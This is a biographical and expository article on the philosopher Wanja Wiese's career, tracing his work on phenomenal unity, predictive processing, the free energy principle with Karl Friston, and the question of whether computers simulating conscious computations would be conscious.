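# Wanja Wiese: a career from Mainz and predictive processing to artificial consciousness in Bochum

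## Philosophy and mathematics in Mainz, up to the doctorate in 2015

Wanja Wiese is a German philosopher of mind with a second degree in mathematics, who has worked at Ruhr University Bochum since 2021. He uses mathematical models of the brain to study consciousness. His work matters to the debate on conscious AI because he separates the question of whether a computer could carry out the same computations as a conscious being from the question of whether that computer would be conscious.

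Wiese studied philosophy and mathematics in parallel at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. *Curriculum Vitae Dr. Wanja Wiese* lists student tutorials in both subjects (one on analysis and linear algebra, others on logic and epistemology) and an exchange year at the mathematics department of Utrecht University (2008–09). Wiese completed a master's degree in philosophy and mathematics in January 2011 and a diploma in mathematics, a degree at the same level, in April 2012.

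Wiese's student jobs and theses show the same split. From September 2009 to the end of 2011 he worked in Kurt Kremer's theory group at the Max Planck Institute for Polymer Research in Mainz. From the winter of 2009 to the summer of 2012 he also worked for Thomas Metzinger, who held the chair of theoretical philosophy. *Publications and Presentations Dr. Wanja Wiese* lists two theses. The master's thesis, finished in 2010 under Metzinger, dealt with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The diploma thesis of 2012, under the mathematician Achim Klenke, concerned computer simulations of polymers (chain molecules) whose segments attract one another. Wiese later took up the question of whether a simulated mind is a mind.

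A scholarship from the Barbara Wengeler foundation, which supports doctoral work between philosophy and neuroscience, funded Wiese from April 2012 to March 2015. *Short Curriculum Vitae* (Wiese, 2024) gives the amount as 39,600 euros. Metzinger and the neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex supervised the dissertation, *Phenomenal Holism. Foundations of an Interdisciplinary Framework for the Problem of Phenomenal Unity*. Wiese defended it summa cum laude in July 2015, and it won the Wengeler foundation's 10,000-euro dissertation award in May 2016. A book on the same subject, *Experienced Wholeness*, followed in 2018.

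### Unity without a self

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Tasting coffee is phenomenally conscious, but regulating blood pressure usually isn't for most people. "Subjective experience" is another term for phenomenal consciousness.

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger made his best-known claim about subjective experience, that there are no selves. He argued that an organism has only a self-model, a representation of itself as a whole, which it cannot recognise as a model. On his theory, people take the content of this model for a thing they are, much as someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and misses the glass. *The Problem With Metzinger*, a hostile essay, quotes a line from the book's first page, "No one ever was or had a self," and then objects that Metzinger relies heavily on the notion of a "process" and cannot exempt it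 from philosophical criticism.

Wiese also adopted Metzinger's way of working, which *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* (Wiese, 2018) describes as an approach at several levels of analysis. In this approach, descriptions of what an experience is like, what it represents and what the neurons do are perspectives on one phenomenon, and together they can yield conditions for when a representation counts as conscious. The "interdisciplinary framework" in the dissertation's title fits this approach.

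Someone at a concert sees the stage, hears the strings and feels the seat, and these experiences occur together, as parts of a whole. Explaining this phenomenal unity is an old problem, and it is harder without a self. Descartes could say that the experiences belong together because one indivisible mind has them all. *The Unity of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relates that he could find no parts in his own mind and inferred that it is not material, since everything material has parts. A philosopher who thinks that no self exists cannot explain the unity this way.

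In *How to solve the problem of phenomenal unity*, Wiese says the task is to describe, in terms of experience itself, how unified experiences differ from disunified ones. The obvious answer, that unified experiences have an added ingredient such as a feeling of togetherness, faces what the philosopher Tim Bayne calls the explanatory regress objection. The feeling would itself have to belong together with the seeing and the hearing it accompanies, which seems to call for a further feeling, and so on.

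Wiese first addressed the problem in print in a chapter with Metzinger, "Desiderata for a mereotopological theory of consciousness", in the collection *Being in Time* (2012). Desiderata are conditions that a theory ought to meet. The chapter, whose subtitle includes the words "first steps towards a formal model", was meant to prepare for a formal theory of unity rather than provide one.

Mereotopology combines mereology, the theory of part and whole, with topology. The usual axioms of mereology are that everything is part of itself, that two different things cannot each be part of the other, and that a part of a part is a part of the whole. These axioms don't determine whether a whole is in one piece. In strong versions of mereology, any two things have a sum, so there is an object consisting of a teacup and the moon. Topology adds the relation of connection, which can be used to define being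 in one piece. A thing is in one piece if, however one divides it in two, the two portions are connected. Topology also provides a way to talk about boundaries.

A formal theory of the unity of consciousness would understandably appeal to someone with Wiese's training. A concertgoer's seeing and hearing make up an experience, whereas one person's headache and another person's view of the sea may well have a sum that nobody experiences. The theory needs some counterpart of connection that holds between the concertgoer's seeing and hearing but not between the two people's experiences. It also needs to specify where one person's consciousness stops. The mathematics could describe the structure of a unified experience very exactly without explaining what a brain has to do to produce one.

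The titles of Wiese's talks suggest that this gap came to matter. In 2011 and 2012 they referred to "the whole parts of consciousness" and mereotopology. A poster in early 2013 covered what Karl Friston's free energy principle can contribute to the study of embodied cognition. By March 2014 mereotopology had dropped out of the titles, and a talk offered "a predictive processing account of phenomenal unity".

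### How predictive processing works

Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth (2015) starts from the fact that the brain has no direct access to the things around it. It has to work out what caused the signals it gets from the eyes, ears, skin and inner organs. To do this, it uses a generative model, an internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory signals.

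The brain uses the model to predict the incoming signal, then compares the prediction with the signal that arrives. Only the difference, the prediction error, needs further processing, and the brain uses it to revise the model so that later predictions fit better. This happens at many levels at once. Higher levels track what changes slowly, such as the presence of a dog in the garden, and give context to lower levels, which track quick changes such as the movement of an edge across the visual field.

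Some errors deserve more trust than others, because some signals are noisier. The measure of this is precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose that the brain's estimate of the distance to a lamp post in fog is 10 metres, with a precision of 1. A visual signal then points to 16 metres, with a precision of 2. The prediction error is 6. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best new estimate is the average of the two values weighted by their precisions:

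(1 × 10 + 2 × 16) / (1 + 2) = 14

The estimate moves by 4, two thirds of the error, because the signal has two thirds of the total precision. The new estimate has a precision of 3, so it will be harder to shift with the next signal. With a precision of 2 for the old estimate and 1 for the signal, the same error would have moved the estimate only to 12.

The brain also has to estimate these precisions. In this theory, attending to something means raising the weight of the errors that concern it. If the brain sets the precision of the senses much too low, its model can outweigh the errors, and Seth suggests that this results in hallucination.

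A second way to get rid of an error is to change the input. The walker in the fog, for example, can step closer to the lamp post. Revising the model to fit the signals is called perceptual inference, and acting so that the signals fit or test the model is called active inference. Seth, who favours the theory, granted that the experiments up to then gave "only circumstantial support" even for its basics. The theory appealed to people in 2015 mostly because it might explain so much with one principle.

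### The review of Hohwy

That promise was also the main appeal of *The Predictive Mind* (2013) by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, the first monograph on what the theory means for philosophy. Wiese (2014), in *Review of The Predictive Mind*, warmly recommended the book but argued that Hohwy had underrated the link between perception and action.

The argument depends on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief that the window is shut ought to fit the world, whereas the world ought to come to fit an intention to shut the window. Hohwy held that perceptual and active inference differ only in this respect, and he described them more than once as taking turns. Wiese asked what would make a brain state one that the world has to fit. Hohwy's text suggests that such a state causes action, and this can mean two things.

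If it means causing action directly, then in the formal theory only low-level errors about the position and movement of the body qualify. These errors cause small bodily movements, and an intention to make tea would not count. If causing action indirectly is enough, then nearly every representation in the brain qualifies, since nearly all of them eventually influence behaviour. But nearly all of them also have to fit the world, so each would be partly a belief and partly an intention. Wiese pointed out that Friston and colleagues, whose free energy principle Hohwy endorses, had drawn this conclusion in 2011.

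If Wiese is right, there are consequences for how the theory treats error and the feeling of doing something. A mismatch with the world makes a belief false but leaves an intention merely unfulfilled. If a brain state has both directions of fit, it is unclear whether a mismatch is a mistake at all, and Wiese suggested that the theory may need a new account of representation, perhaps one that allows for degrees. People can also usually tell whether they moved their arm or somebody pushed it. If active inference shades into perceptual inference, this clear feeling cannot consist in consciously experienced active inference.

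Hohwy could respond by distinguishing the two processes by whether the model or the input changes when the error shrinks, rather than by what causes what. That would considerably weaken the point about agency but do little to weaken the point about error, since the same representation could still take part in both processes. On timing, at least, Seth was closer to Wiese. He wrote that the two processes are mostly assumed to run continuously and simultaneously.

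### The commentary on Seth

Wiese (2015) next criticized Seth's paper in a commentary, *Perceptual Presence in the Kuhnian-Popperian Bayesian Brain*. Seth's paper appeared in Open MIND, a collection that Metzinger edited with the philosopher Jennifer Windt. Wiese was a doctoral student at the time, and Seth was a supervisor of the dissertation.

The first half is about how a brain rejects a hypothesis. Seth had compared perception with science and distinguished actions meant to confirm a model, to disconfirm it or to decide between rivals. One of his examples was a starfish-shaped robot that forms several models of its own body, makes movements for which the models predict different feedback, and discards those whose predictions are wrong. Wiese thought this picture of falsification was too simple. For Karl Popper, a single contrary observation can refute a scientific law because the prediction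 follows from the law by deduction. A generative model only makes its predictions probable, so a large error makes the model less likely but does not refute it.

Imre Lakatos's refinement of Popper fits better. Lakatos held that scientists give up a theory only when they have a replacement that predicts more and some of the extra predictions come true. Wiese illustrates this with a wet lawn. Rain and the sprinkler explain it equally well, until the neighbour's lawn turns out to be wet too. Rain explains both lawns, so although the sprinkler could still have been on, there is no need to assume it was.

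Other cases look more like Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions, in which a new framework replaces the old one without necessarily being closer to the truth. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people mostly see one at a time, and the two alternate. Each model leaves half the input unexplained, so errors build up until perception switches to the other. Neither percept is more accurate. Wiese noted that this may support Seth's own view that the brain's models serve to keep the organism in a viable state more than to represent the world accurately.

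The second half concerns perceptual presence, the sense that something is really there. A tomato on the table seems real and seems to have a back, while an afterimage does not. Seth explained this by counterfactual richness, meaning that the brain's model of the tomato covers many ways the sensory signals would change if one moved, turned it or picked it up. Wiese offered counterexamples in both directions. Smells seem present, though one can do little to them (a case from the philosopher Michael Madary). A racing game on a screen responds in many ways to what the player does, yet the cars do not seem to be really there.

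Wiese proposed that the cars lack causal integration. The brain represents them as unable to affect the room, for example by coming out of the screen and knocking over a glass. This accounts for the racing game, but Wiese immediately found a problem with it. Someone with an obsessive fear of germs represents the contamination as passing from door handle to hand to everything else, so it is thoroughly integrated, yet it does not seem present in the way a tomato does. Wiese ended the commentary with three features (the third is how far a representation stays the same across perspectives) and did not settle which of them matters. The examples rest on his own sense of what such experiences are like, and he said that some of them might not survive further research.

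Wiese drew on experimental evidence from Peter König's group in Osnabrück, which had built a belt that always vibrates on the side facing magnetic north. People wore it for weeks and learned how the vibration shifts as they turn. On a straightforward reading of Seth's account, the belt or the vibrations should have come to feel more real. Instead, the wearers reported that the touch receded into the background and that their perception of space changed. Wiese took this to suggest that familiarity with an object may make its connections to other things feel more real, rather than the object itself.

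In his reply, *Inference to the Best Prediction*, Seth called the commentary "incisive". He accepted that presence should be separated from the experience of something as an object, and drew a new distinction between active inference that serves knowledge and active inference that serves control.

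## Predictive processing and the unity of experience, 2015 to 2020

In April 2015, three months before defending his dissertation, Wiese became a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer in Metzinger's group at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, and he stayed until March 2021. The university lists him as manager and web administrator of the MIND Group, Metzinger's network of younger researchers, and as manager of a project on minimal phenomenal experience, the simplest kind of conscious experience. According to Metzinger's university page, Wiese also edited a volume for Metzinger's sixtieth birthday and a new open-access journal, *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, both with Sascha Fink and Jennifer Windt. He taught every year, on subjects including time consciousness, Hermann von Helmholtz, and Plato and Aristotle on mathematics.

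### What counts as predictive processing

In 2017 Metzinger and Wiese published *Philosophy and Predictive Processing*, a free online collection. Its contributors did not all mean the same thing by "predictive processing", so the opening paper, *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* (Wiese and Metzinger, 2017), lists twelve of its features, roughly in order of importance. "Vanilla" refers to a plain version that most researchers in the field would probably accept.

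Seven of the features are necessary for anything to count as predictive processing in the collection. Most are familiar from Seth's account: statistical estimates in a hierarchy, predictions from one level to another, errors weighted by precision, and action, which also helps the organism keep things like blood sugar and blood oxygen within bounds. The others are that signals from higher levels shape perception all the time, even when the input is clear, and that reducing errors over the long run approximates Bayesian inference, the rational way to revise old information in the light of new evidence. Plain predictive coding, which engineers use to compress data, requires neither a hierarchy nor action.

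The link with Bayesian inference is the least obvious of the seven, because reducing errors and calculating probabilities look like different activities. Wiese and Metzinger start from the fact that one sensory effect can have many causes. A small ball nearby and a large ball far away can cast the same image on the eye. The brain cannot tell from the image alone which ball is there, so it needs prior information to make a good guess.

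They illustrate guessing and checking with a teacher who finds an insulting note on the desk, written in blue ink with a fountain pen. Only three students have fountain pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher suspects A, has A write out the same message, and compares the ink. If the teacher initially gave A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, a mismatch lowers A to 0 and raises B and C to 1/2 each. The brain can't check possible causes one at a time, because they are endless and the world keeps changing. Exact Bayesian calculation can also be intractable, but repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce the error is a practical way to get close to the same answer.

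The other five features are more open to dispute. One is that an organism has no direct access to its surroundings and can only infer them. This is basic to Hohwy's version, but the philosopher Andy Clark, among others, contests it. The last is Friston's free energy principle. Wiese and Metzinger asked contributors to indicate which features their arguments needed and which they rejected, so readers could see, for example, whether an argument about perception depended on Friston's principle.

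None of the seven core features mentions consciousness, and Wiese and Metzinger expected most of what the process generates to be unconscious. Philosophers who want to explain experience with this theory therefore have to say which aspect it explains.

In his 2017 article "Action is enabled by systematic misrepresentations", Wiese also returned to the problem about error that he had found in Hohwy's book. According to predictive processing, a person raises an arm because the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm and the muscles then make the prediction true. The prediction is false until the arm moves, but a brain that corrected it straight away would never move the arm.

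### Experienced Wholeness

Wiese focused on the unity of experience. *Experienced wholeness* (Wiese, 2018) divides the problem into describing what it is like to experience a whole and working out what a brain computes when someone has such an experience.

The book covers several kinds of whole: single objects, groups of objects, bodily experiences, successions of events, and the attentional structure of consciousness, in which some things stand out and others recede. An account that fits one kind may not fit the others, because a flock of starlings, unlike a cup, has gaps in it, and a melody takes time.

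Wiese argues mainly against what he calls the single state conception. On this view, a concertgoer's seeing and hearing are unified because one overall conscious state includes both. Wiese argues that such a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problem. The view is about the number of conscious states and doesn't describe the experience of unity. Someone could agree that the concertgoer is in a single state and still not know what it is like for that state to be single.

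The book also addresses a regress that threatens any feeling of togetherness. It connects the problem with the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who argued that a relation joining two things would itself need joining to each of them. Wiese sorts the possible replies into four kinds. Experiences might rest on a common fundament, some phenomenal glue might hold them together, a whole might replace its parts so that nothing remains to be joined, or the unity might consist in a disposition. Wiese combines these replies in a "mélange model" rather than choosing one.

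He is also wary of strong holism, roughly the view that no part of an experience could be as it is in a different whole. If that were true, hearing someone cough in a theatre would change how the stage looks. Wiese prefers a hierarchy, in which notes belong to a phrase and phrases to a melody. In his account, experienced wholes are multiple, come in degrees, and show some invariance, as when a melody stays the same in a new key although every note is different.

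His positive proposal, the regularity account, generalises Gestalt psychology's law of common fate, by which things that move together look as if they belong together. In Wiese's version, experienced wholes correspond to a hierarchy of connecting regularities, which the brain tracks by reducing prediction error at many levels.

The flock shows how this could work. To predict 200 starlings separately, a brain would need 200 estimates of speed and direction. If it estimates the movement of the flock, it needs one estimate and some small corrections, and each bird's position then helps to predict the others'. The same idea applies at lower levels of processing, where the colour and shape of one bird go together, and at higher levels, where the sight of a violinist's bow predicts the next sound. Wiese extends it to synaesthesia (in which, for example, people experience colours when they hear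 sounds), emotions and deliberate attention.

On the regularity account, experiences are unified when a single brain tracks a regularity that connects them. The earlier work on parts and wholes lacked such a relation, which joins one person's experiences but not those of two people. The account also allows for degrees of unity, and the book discusses states in which experience is more or less unified than usual.

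Wiese's account has two weak points. The pressure of the seat and the sound of the violins belong to the same experience, but there is hardly any regularity between them. Wiese can reply that they are less closely unified than the bow and the sound, which seems right but doesn't explain why they belong to the same experience at all. More seriously, the brain tracks plenty of regularities without any experience, for instance in keeping a walker upright, so the account can explain why conscious contents group as they do but not why they are conscious. A. Downey reviewed the book for the journal *Philosophical Psychology* in 2020.

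### A model in place of a theory

In 2018 Wiese complained that there was still no mature science of consciousness more than a decade after *Being No One*. In *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* (2020), he suggested a way to make progress without settling which theory is right. He developed the suggestion from a proposal about "information generation" by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and colleagues.

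A system generates information in this sense if it can store something in compressed form and later expand it into a detailed representation. Unzipping a file does not count, because that only returns what somebody put in. A brain, however, uses a generative model to expand a plan to reach for a glass into predictions of what the arm will feel. These predictions depend on the present situation, which the compressed plan did not contain. Kanai and colleagues held that consciousness requires this ability, and they were open to the idea that it is also sufficient. In that case, even a variational autoencoder would be conscious. Such a neural network learns to compress, say, a picture of a face into a short list of numbers and to produce a face from such a list.

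The proposed link between consciousness and information generation rested on evidence from behaviour such as planning or responding after a delay, which seems to require both. Wiese pointed out that this doesn't show that either one requires the other. Similarly, all penguins are birds and all penguins swim, but it doesn't follow that all birds swim or that everything that swims is a bird. He still accepted that consciousness requires information generation, mainly because the idea fits a wide range of theories and phenomena, from regret to dreaming.

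He rejected the claim that it is enough, for three reasons. Some experiments suggest that people can hold information in working memory without being conscious of it. The claim is also nearly empty unless it is linked to possible action, and a variational autoencoder can't act. Finally, arguing over sufficiency distracts from what existing theories have in common.

Wiese wanted to use the common ground for what he called a minimal unifying model. Such a model includes only necessary features of (most) conscious experiences and highlights assumptions that existing theories share. It describes the features in a "determinable" way, meaning that others can make the description more specific, just as "coloured" can be narrowed to "blue" and then to "azure". Researchers could likewise specify information generation step by step and derive predictions as they go.

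A theory of consciousness has to define what needs explaining and then explain it. A minimal unifying model mostly does the first, but it is more likely to be true than any of the theories it draws on. Suppose two rival theories have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, they can't both be true, and both imply that consciousness requires information generation. Then the shared claim has a probability of at least 0.5. It is less informative than either theory, though, and if most current theories share a mistake, the model will contain it too.

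Wiese limited the proposal to "structured" consciousness, in which people experience objects in space, events in time and themselves as subjects. The proposal may not cover the pure awareness that some meditators report, which was the subject of the project he managed for Metzinger. Wiese used "minimal" to describe the least demanding model of ordinary experiences, while Metzinger used it to describe the simplest experience.

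Others took up the idea but not always his candidate. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, proposed precision and complexity as further elements and noted that they could be kept even if information generation proved unnecessary. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* is more doubtful about convergence, because theorists might have to give up their own conceptions of what "consciousness" means, and a compromise might explain less. This is a fair worry about Wiese's plan, since he meant the model to define what has to be explained.

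### Animals and machines

In *Minimal models of consciousness*, a preprint posted in July 2023, Wiese applied the approach to systems that may or may not be conscious. The preprint distinguishes three ways for a model or measure to be minimal: it can leave out fine detail, distort to simplify, or cover only some of the relevant factors. A detailed account of human neurons is of little use for an octopus or a robot, but a more abstract account might apply to them as well as to humans.

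Models that state only necessary conditions for consciousness are useful for showing that a system is not conscious. If consciousness required a certain fine-grained causal structure, for example, conventional computers might be ruled out. But Wiese calls any claim about what every possible conscious system needs "extraordinarily strong". The conditions are also hard to formulate, because nearly everything meets them if they are too general, and they may describe only human beings if they are too specific. Measures that work on people don't help much either. The perturbational complexity index, which estimates how integrated and varied brain activity is, can distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia, but using it on a machine would go beyond the evidence.

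His main example is the conscious Turing machine of the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum. It is a mathematical version of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processors at once. In their model, the processors submit chunks of information to a knockout tournament, and the winning chunk is broadcast to all of them.

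A chunk's chance of winning doesn't depend on where in the tournament it starts. In a simple version, a chunk wins each match with a probability proportional to its weight, and the winner carries the combined weight of both into the next round. Take four chunks with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the heaviest meets the 2 first, its chance of winning overall is 4/6 × 6/8 = 1/2. If it meets a 1 first, the chance is 4/5 × 5/8, which is also 1/2. This follows from the mathematics alone, so it holds whether the tournament runs on neurons or silicon. The proof doesn't show whether any brain runs such a tournament, or whether running one is enough for experience.

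Wiese was already speaking about machines in December 2016, when he gave a talk entitled "Must artificial consciousness be embodied?" at a workshop on conscious artificial systems in Tübingen. Predictive processing can support either answer. If the predictions that matter most are the ones that keep a body alive, a program on a server seems to lack something essential, but if only the computations matter, a program could perform them for a simulated body. In September 2017 he spoke in Santa Fe on consciousness and morphological computation, in which the shape and material of a body do work that a controller would otherwise have to do, as when springy legs steady a runner. The 2020 paper required only a connection to possible action, which is a weaker demand than embodiment.

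The Mainz group also treated machine consciousness as an ethical matter. Metzinger (2013) had written that the risk of creating artificial suffering, deliberately or by accident, had been ignored for too long, and he thanks Wiese for comments on an essay about suffering. Wiese gave talks in 2017 and 2018 on how to model the value that experiences, including pleasure and pain, have for whoever has them. One talk used "lexical vectors", lists of numbers compared entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. In such an ordering, no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one.

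In 2019 Wiese and Metzinger contributed the chapter "Androids dream of virtual sheep" to *Blade Runner 2049*, a book of philosophical essays on the film of the same name. The film's characters include manufactured humans and a holographic companion, and one question the book takes up is what, if anything, it is like to be a hologram. The chapter's title replaces the "electric" sheep of Philip K. Dick's novel with virtual ones. Wiese was using similar terms for human perception at the time, in talks such as "Perception as Augmented Reality" (2018) and "Is conscious perception a virtual reality generated by our brains?" (2019). If human perception is already a virtual reality, the fact that an android's world is artificial is no reason to either deny or believe that the android has experiences.

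Wiese also taught and gave public talks on these questions. In the winter of 2017–18 he taught a seminar on transhumanism, science fiction and the denial of mortality, and in February 2018 he gave a talk at a Mainz secondary school that covered topics from the Turing test to superintelligence. In the summer of 2019, after a stay with Friston's group in London, he taught a university course called "Philosophy of AI". At the end of that August he gave a talk to the Berlin rationalist community titled "From Predictive Engines to Conscious Machines and Uploading?" Uploading means copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer in the hope that the person survives there. A perfect copy of the brain's predictions and prediction errors would fulfil that hope only if running them were enough for experience.

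## Work with Karl Friston on the free energy principle, 2018 to 2022

From December 2018 to February 2019, Wiese was a visiting scholar at the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging at University College London, as a guest of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to Wiese's 2024 CV, he had already given a talk on probabilistic representations and consciousness to the centre's Theoretical Neurobiology Group in February 2018. During his stay he gave the group two more talks, both on Johann Friedrich Herbart, a German philosopher who tried in the early nineteenth century to describe the competition between ideas with equations. The second was titled "From Herbart's Mechanics of the Mind to Bayesian Mechanics". Bayesian mechanics is Friston's term for the mathematics that he and Wiese then applied to consciousness, life and mental illness in four joint papers.

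### The free energy principle

Friston, Wiese and the Harvard sleep researcher Allan Hobson begin *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020) with what it takes for a thing to last. A thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A person's body temperature, for example, stays near 37 degrees in most weather. Someone who checked at random moments would find the person in some states often and in others almost never, so each state has a probability. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.693 for a state with a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 for one with a probability of 0.01. A system that lasts will behave, on average, as if it were trying to keep its surprisal low.

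The principle also requires a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between a system's internal and external states. In a bacterium, the internal states are those of the chemistry inside the cell, and the external states are those of the surrounding fluid. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as those of the receptors on the cell's surface, and active states, such as those of the motors that make it swim. Internal states don't directly influence sensory states, and external states don't directly influence active states. Someone who knew the blanket states completely would learn nothing more about the internal states by observing the external ones.

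For each blanket state there is then an average internal state, and there is also a set of probabilities for what is going on outside. Because the two go together, one can treat the internal state as encoding an estimate of the outside. Variational free energy measures how well the system is doing, given such an estimate:

free energy = surprisal + divergence of the estimated from the true probabilities

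The divergence is zero if the estimate is exactly right and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal.

Suppose that a cat and a fox are equally likely to be in the garden. The cat would cause a rustle with a probability of 0.8, the fox with a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693. After a rustle, the true probabilities are 80% for the cat and 20% for the fox. If the listener's estimate stays at 50/50, the divergence is

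0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

and free energy is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. If the estimate moves to 80/20, the divergence disappears and free energy falls to 0.693. No better estimate exists. To get any lower, the listener has to act and bring about a more probable sensation; one with a probability of 0.9 would have a surprisal of only 0.105. Like exact Bayesian inference, surprisal is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the theory works with free energy instead.

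### Two kinds of probability

The main idea of the 2020 paper is a distinction between the probabilities of a system's states and the probabilities that those states encode. Suppose the garden rustles half the time and is silent the other half. Rustling supports an estimate of 80% cat and 20% fox, and silence supports the reverse. The brain state that encodes "80% cat, 20% fox" then has a probability of 0.5, while the percentages it encodes are about the animals in the garden.

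Friston and colleagues gave each kind of probability its own geometry, in which distance measures how much one distribution differs from another. A change in the listener's brain can be a movement in both geometries. They proposed this double description as a mathematical basis for the contrast between matter and mind, and named the resulting view Markovian monism. It holds that there is fundamentally only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property, and that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket.

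The mathematics doesn't refute dualism, since someone who believes in irreducible mental properties can accept every equation, but those properties would then have nothing to do with the blanket. Several other positions are compatible with both claims, including neutral monism, on which reality is fundamentally neither mental nor physical. Friston and colleagues preferred physicalism. Neutral monism would require every system with a blanket to really represent probabilities, and even a single cell would have a mind. Describing a lectern as believing that the best way to persist is to do nothing doesn't give it that belief.

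On their physicalist reading, simple systems only behave as if they had beliefs, and some unconscious systems differ from conscious ones only in degree. For example, systems vary in how far into the future their generative models reach and whether they compare several courses of action. "Conscious" would then be a vague word like "heap". Adding one grain to a few grains of sand never seems to make a heap, yet a heap consists of nothing but grains. Similarly, people who think they can imagine an unconscious physical duplicate of a person may be imagining something slightly different from that person.

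This analogy is limited because anyone who knows where all the grains are can tell that there is a heap, but it isn't obvious that complete knowledge of a brain's probabilities would reveal an experience. Friston and colleagues used "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions and explicitly set subjective experience aside. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* notes that the view includes no mechanism by which consciousness comes about. According to *The Awareness-First Theory* (2026), the view relates the physical and informational descriptions of a system but leaves open why experience should accompany either.

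### Life, mind and a referee's question

If a cell behaves as if it had beliefs, mind may begin with life. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind* (2021), Wiese and Friston distinguished two versions of this idea. On the weak version, every living thing has a basic mind, whose states are directed at things without representing them. On the strong version, the concepts that explain basic minds are also central to explaining minds that represent things.

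Wiese and Friston defended the strong version. They argued that genuine representation can be grounded in "as-if representationality", which the free energy principle implies for all living systems and which connects the two kinds of mind. The principle alone doesn't establish that anything computes or represents, so they also relied on a separate account of what it means for a physical mechanism to compute.

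The journal published the referees' reports on Wiese and Friston's paper. One referee doubted that living things differ from other self-maintaining processes in how quickly they fall apart, since some candles burn for days and some mayflies live for only 24 hours. The other asked, without insisting on a reply, whether the continuity of life and mind is compatible with artificial intelligence. Some philosophers had concluded that if mind essentially depends on life, the prospects for AI are poor. Their other joint paper of 2021 contains something close to an answer.

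### From neural to computational correlates

Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, start from the philosopher David Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for states of consciousness. A classic candidate for the neural correlate of visual experience is synchronised oscillations at around 40 to 70 hertz in the visual cortex, which Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990.

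Even if such a correlation holds, it doesn't explain why this activity rather than another accompanies experience. It is also hard to extend to damaged brains, let alone to things without neurons. Some evidence also suggests that how activity develops across the whole brain matters more than where it occurs. Wiese and Friston therefore recommended also looking for computational correlates, meaning computations that accompany consciousness in living organisms.

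The psychologist Axel Cleeremans had proposed in 2005 that conscious processing has two features. It involves stable, strong and distinctive representations, and it involves representations of other representations. Wiese and Friston showed that very simple systems have some of these features. Cleeremans used "strength" to mean partly the number of units that carry a representation. Under the free energy principle, only averages over internal states encode probabilities, so every neural representation involves many units. If the probabilities follow bell curves, minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction error, and an error signal already represents how far off another representation is.

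By this standard even single cells would meet part of Cleeremans's description. Wiese and Friston concluded that computational correlates are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, which fits the minimal unifying model Wiese had proposed in 2020. In doubtful cases, a system that lacks a necessary condition is not conscious, but it could lack a sufficient condition and still be conscious.

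The hardest doubtful cases are what Tim Bayne and colleagues call islands of awareness, streams of consciousness with no sensory input and no way to influence behaviour. Candidates include a brain kept alive outside the skull, brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain but left with its blood supply. The free energy principle is about systems that sense and act, so it doesn't seem to cover these cases.

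Wiese and Friston treated these cases like sleep. Free energy can also be written as the sum of inaccuracy and complexity, where complexity is how far the estimate has moved from what the system assumed beforehand. In the garden, moving from 50/50 to 80/20 raises complexity from 0 to 0.193 but lowers inaccuracy from 0.916 to 0.500, so free energy falls. A brain cut off from its senses can't improve its accuracy, but it can still reduce complexity by removing redundant parts of its model.

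This result looks wrong, because measurements associate consciousness with high complexity. Wiese and Friston replied that an accurate model of a complicated world has to be complicated, and remains so during a temporary disconnection. They added that the usual measurements concern the probabilities of neural states, while a computational correlate concerns the probabilities those states encode, and they sketched how one might measure complexity in the second sense. Their reply is convincing for sleepers, who have had years of input, but much less so for laboratory-grown tissue that has never had any.

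### Being conscious and simulating consciousness

If computational correlates are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, a machine might have all of them and experience nothing. Wiese and Friston wanted to allow for this while still giving a computational explanation of consciousness, but the two aims are in tension. An explanation of behaviour seems to leave out experience. An explanation of the computations inside a conscious being would apply just as well to an unconscious machine that performs the same ones, so something besides the computations has to make the difference.

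Their candidate is the way a system's computations contribute to its continued existence. They imagined a much-improved successor to Siri or Alexa that passes a version of the Turing test. It gives sensible answers, but it would continue to exist even if it answered with nonsense. A living creature's survival, by contrast, depends systematically on how it registers and deals with the world.

Under the free energy principle, an organism computes through causal relations between its own internal, blanket and external states. The internal states that encode probabilities about the world are also physical states of the organism, and their dynamics help keep it in existence. Describing this process by how probable those states are is equivalent to describing it by what they encode.

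A computer simulation of the organism also has internal, blanket and external states, but they belong to a virtual machine, which exists in software. In the organism, a sensory state can directly change an internal state. In a computer with a von Neumann architecture, where memory and central processor are separate, two numbers in memory stand for these states. The processor reads the first number, calculates, and writes the second. The result is the same, but every influence between the simulated states has to pass through the processor, so the causal flow in the virtual machine differs from the causal flow in the physical computer.

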